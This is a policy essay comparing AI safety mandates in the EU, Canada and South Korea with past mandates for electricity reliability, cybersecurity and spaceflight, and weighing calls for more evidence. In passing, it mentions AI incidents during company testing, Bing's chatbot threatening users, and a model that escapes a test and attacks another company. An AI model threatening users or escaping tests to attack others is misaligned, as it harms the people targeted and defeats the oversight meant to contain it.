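According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the European Commission has been able since August 2, 2026 to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million. A company with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million, 300 times California's maximum for one violation.

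The Commission has few people to use these powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of a contact point for AI supervision by March 2026, seven months after the deadline (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese business news report).

The AI Office nevertheless moved quickly. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 and asked companies with the most powerful models extra questions (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

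*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in the autumn the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many security incidents there had been over the summer, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report, which cited unnamed people, that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies that could open that month or in January. Officially, the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

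An investigation would test the limits of the act, which exempts research, because both companies' incidents happened during testing. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research, but legal experts doubt that the act covers this. If the companies won, Europe could still impose large fines over released models but would have little power over incidents during testing, the kind that has alarmed legislators most.

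### Canada's bill and South Korea's law

Canada introduced its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release. The bill would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" systems, with fines of up to 5% of global revenue for the worst offences. But it left "high-impact" to be defined in later regulations, so legislators would have had to approve heavy penalties without knowing who might face them. Critics also complained that the government had consulted too few people and given enforcement to the department that promotes the AI industry.

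The government had put the act in the same bill as a major rewrite of privacy law, which slowed the bill in committee because members had to settle disputes about both. The minister proposed extensive amendments in late 2023, which addressed some of the criticism but also gave the committee more to read. The bill was still in committee in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign and suspended Parliament, ending all unfinished government bills, including this one.

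Legislators never voted down the Canadian act, so its failure isn't good evidence that they opposed AI rules. A separate bill that defined its terms might have passed in time. The government had launched a voluntary code for advanced generative AI in September 2023 as a stopgap ahead of the act, and the code remained in place after the bill failed.

South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act almost unanimously in December 2024, three weeks after the president's failed attempt to impose martial law. Members had been introducing AI bills since 2020, and the final act combined 19 of them. As in Europe, no disaster prompted the law. Legislators wanted to promote a domestic industry as well as regulate it, and much of the act covers research, data centres and support for small companies.

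The act took effect in January 2026. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and label its output. Companies that offer AI for sensitive uses, such as health care or lending, need a risk management plan and human oversight. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life and report the results to the science ministry, which also writes the detailed rules.

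The maximum fine under South Korea's AI law is 30 million won, about $20,000, or 0.004% of revenue for a company with $500 million a year. The ministry also promised a grace period of at least a year, so companies faced no fines before January 2027. Korean companies had complained about vague terms and compliance costs, and the grace period gave them time to adapt. The law's duties on developers go further on paper than California's, but a developer that ignored them would lose very little money, which helps explain why such a law could pass.

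### Electricity after the 2003 blackout

American utilities began writing voluntary reliability standards in 1968, three years after a blackout in the Northeast. In the late 1990s their organisation, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), asked Congress to make the standards mandatory. Utilities had started to compete with each other, and NERC worried that they would stop spending money on precautions that mainly protected their neighbours. Bills to make the standards mandatory stalled.

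In August 2003 a failure that began in Ohio cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Investigators found that companies had violated several of the industry's voluntary standards. In 2005 Congress passed the Energy Policy Act, which provided for mandatory standards and fines of up to $1 million a day. The first 83 standards became binding in June 2007, nearly four years after the blackout and 39 years after the industry began writing them.

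NERC still writes and enforces the standards. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them and can reject a standard or order NERC to address a problem, but it can't write its own. Utilities therefore kept much of their control over the rules, and each got some assurance that the others would follow them. Many could also recover the cost of complying from customers, because regulators set their prices to cover reasonable expenses.

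An opinion article from CEPA, a Washington think tank, recommends the same arrangement for AI. It argues that a bill like SB 1047 could not pass Congress, whereas a proposal for a similar self-regulating body for water utility cybersecurity had Republican sponsors and industry support. It suggests that the AI developers' own Frontier Model Forum could become the standards body. The article concedes that AI companies would prefer no mandate at all, and that an industry-run body might write lax standards.

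The comparison has other weaknesses. NERC had 37 years of practice by the time Congress gave its standards legal force, and engineers largely knew what kept a grid running. AI developers can't be sure of passing their costs on, and they believe they are in a race. The closest similarity is that NERC said it wanted a mandate because competition made voluntary compliance harder to sustain, and AI companies say the same about voluntary restraint.

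### Cybersecurity after the failed 2012 bill

In February 2012 Senators Joe Lieberman and Susan Collins introduced a bill to let the Department of Homeland Security set security requirements for companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power plants. Intelligence officials had warned of a devastating attack, but none had happened in the United States. The US Chamber of Commerce and many Republicans opposed the bill as a burden on business.

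The sponsors rewrote the bill in July to make the standards voluntary and give companies that adopted them some protection from lawsuits. The Chamber still objected, partly because it expected regulators to make the standards mandatory later. In August, 52 senators voted to end debate, eight fewer than needed. A second attempt in November got 51 votes.

President Obama then ordered NIST to write a voluntary framework with industry's help. NIST published it in February 2014, two years after the original bill.

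Binding cybersecurity rules for US pipelines came only after an attack that many Americans noticed. In May 2021 a cyberattack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a major fuel line to the East Coast. Within three weeks the Transportation Security Administration ordered pipeline companies to report cyber incidents, and in July it required specific protections. The agency already had the legal authority to do both. In 2022 Congress passed a law that will require companies in many critical industries to report serious cyber incidents to the government.

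The sponsor of an AI bill might conclude from the 2012 vote that making the bill's standards voluntary will not always win over its opponents. They may fight voluntary standards too if they see them as a step towards mandatory ones.

### Spaceflight and the long wait for experience

In 2004 SpaceShipOne became the first privately funded craft to carry a person into space. Congress responded that December by barring the Federal Aviation Administration from regulating the safety of passengers and crew for eight years, except to restrict a design or practice that had caused a death, a serious injury or a close call. Legislators wanted companies to try different designs before the government chose among them. Passengers have to acknowledge in writing that the government hasn't certified the craft as safe.

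Space tourism developed far more slowly than Congress expected. In 2012 there was still little experience to learn from, so Congress extended its ban on FAA rules to protect the people aboard commercial spacecraft. A test flight of Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke apart in 2014 and killed one of its two pilots. The following year Congress extended the ban again, until 2023. After several shorter extensions, it now runs until January 2028, more than 23 years after it began. The FAA has published recommended practices, and committees of companies and other experts write voluntary standards.

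The ban, which supporters of a moratorium on AI rules could cite as a precedent, protects companies only from rules about people who have chosen to fly. Companies still need an FAA licence to launch, and the agency caps the risk to everyone else at an average of one casualty in 10,000 launches. These are a licensing requirement and a performance standard, the two strictest kinds of binding rule. People who might die from an AI-assisted biological weapon are more like bystanders to a launch than passengers, because they have not chosen to take the risk.

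The ban is a better guide to what happens when legislators postpone rules without deciding what they need to learn first. The original law set a date but no test for whether the industry was ready, and each time the date approached, companies could say it was still too early.

### Whether legislators should wait for evidence

Opponents of AI mandates often want more evidence before government acts. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) responds that industries have long used this demand to delay regulation. A cancer doctor told Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called the science of global warming "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". In 2024 members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 complained of its "misplaced emphasis on hypothetical risks".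 The paper blacks out the subjects of these passages and asks readers to guess which one is about AI.

Calls for more evidence of AI's dangers closely resemble those once made about tobacco and climate change, but the resemblance proves little about whether the dangers are real. People would ask for evidence in much the same words whether a danger was real or imaginary. Tobacco and climate change are also famous examples because the doubters were wrong, so a list of such cases leaves out false alarms.

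Their stronger argument is that legislators may never get the evidence unless the law requires companies to produce it. Developers know the most about how their models fail and have good reasons not to disclose what they know. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Lawyers advise companies not to describe dangers in writing, because a plaintiff could use the documents in court. The industry also employs or funds many of the researchers who might otherwise investigate.

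Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these rules produce the missing evidence and cost companies much less.

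One comparison covers 15 AI safety measures, including model registration, risk assessments and incident reports, in seven countries and blocs as of February 2025. The EU had nine in full and five in part. South Korea had three in full and five in part. Canada and the US federal government each had one, a government institute to study AI safety. None of the seven let courts judge a developer by comparing its safety documents with its competitors', which SB 1047 would have allowed.

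The main objection to early binding rules is that they can lock in the wrong practice. Ojanen and colleagues describe this problem as the Collingridge dilemma, in which people can't foresee a technology's risks until it is in wide use, and by then it is hard to control. The EU's guidance on writing laws recommends less prescriptive rules so that legislators don't lock in one technical solution.

The EU's AI Act provides evidence both for and against binding rules. It set deadlines for high-risk systems before anyone had written the standards, and the EU then had to postpone the deadlines. But without the act, the Commission would have had much less power to question OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

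Process rules can also be wrong. Europe's definition of a serious incident was out of date before the law passed. LawAI finds a similar flaw in California's SB 53, which often wouldn't require a report when a model escapes from a test and attacks another company. A California order now directs officials to recommend a better definition. A mistake in a reporting rule usually does less harm than a mistake in a ban, because the developer can still release its product while legislators fix the wording. This makes Casper and colleagues' distinction useful, as long as legislators do fix such mistakes.

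The distinction is less likely to satisfy companies. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that reports could lead to stricter rules or lawsuits, but argue that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded people. A company that expects unflattering evidence has good reason to oppose collecting it. The Chamber of Commerce had a similar worry about voluntary cybersecurity standards in 2012.

### What the successful mandates had in common

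| Case | What prompted action | Who wrote the detailed standard | What industry gained | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | ChatGPT, for the rules on models | Independent experts, with companies' input | One law for 27 countries and a recognised way to comply | Five years from proposal to enforcement |
| South Korea | Growth of AI and hopes for a domestic industry | Science ministry | Public support, low fines and a grace period | Over five years from the first bills to the law taking effect |
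| Electricity | 2003 blackout | Industry body, with federal approval | Control over the text and the same rules for competitors | Nearly four years from the blackout |
| Canada | Concern about harm and bias | Left to later regulations | Little certainty about who was covered | Bill died after two and a half years |
| Cybersecurity | Officials' warnings | NIST, with industry | Guidance without penalties | Two years from the failed bill's introduction to the voluntary framework |
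| Spaceflight | First private crewed flight | Companies and expert committees | Freedom from most passenger-safety rules | Ban in place since 2004 |

In the EU, South Korea and the electricity industry, companies got something they wanted along with the mandate. The EU's offer is closest to what AI companies want from Congress, because one European law largely replaces the different rules that 27 countries might have written. Preemption would give American companies the same benefit, but that deal is harder to make because states would lose laws they have already passed.

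The successful mandates also gave companies about two years between the law's passage and the first possible penalty. Illinois similarly postponed audits until 2028. A delay makes a law easier to accept, but it also gives opponents time to weaken it, as happened to Europe's high-risk rules.

Europe and South Korea adopted binding rules without needing a disaster, and the fatal crash in 2014 didn't lead to passenger-safety rules in the United States. But in the American cases where mandates passed, they followed a blackout and a fuel shortage that affected millions of people. The AI incidents of 2026 alarmed legislators but disrupted few voters' lives, which may be one reason Congress still hasn't acted.

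Mandates therefore meet resistance outside the United States and in industries other than AI. France and Germany wanted to protect their developers much as California's governor did, and American businesses fought cybersecurity standards before ChatGPT was released. American procedure probably makes the resistance more effective. The cybersecurity bill's 52 votes would have been enough in a chamber that decided by simple majority.

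Six hand-picked cases can't show what causes a mandate to pass. An irrelevant feature present in three of the six would have a 1 in 20 chance of matching exactly the three that produced a mandate. Someone who checked ten such features, all unrelated to each other, would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one perfect match. The cases also differ in their political systems, their decades and the dangers involved. A much better test would be to track every safety mandate proposed in several legislatures over the same period, including forgotten ones, and check whether bills that offered companies something in return passed more often.
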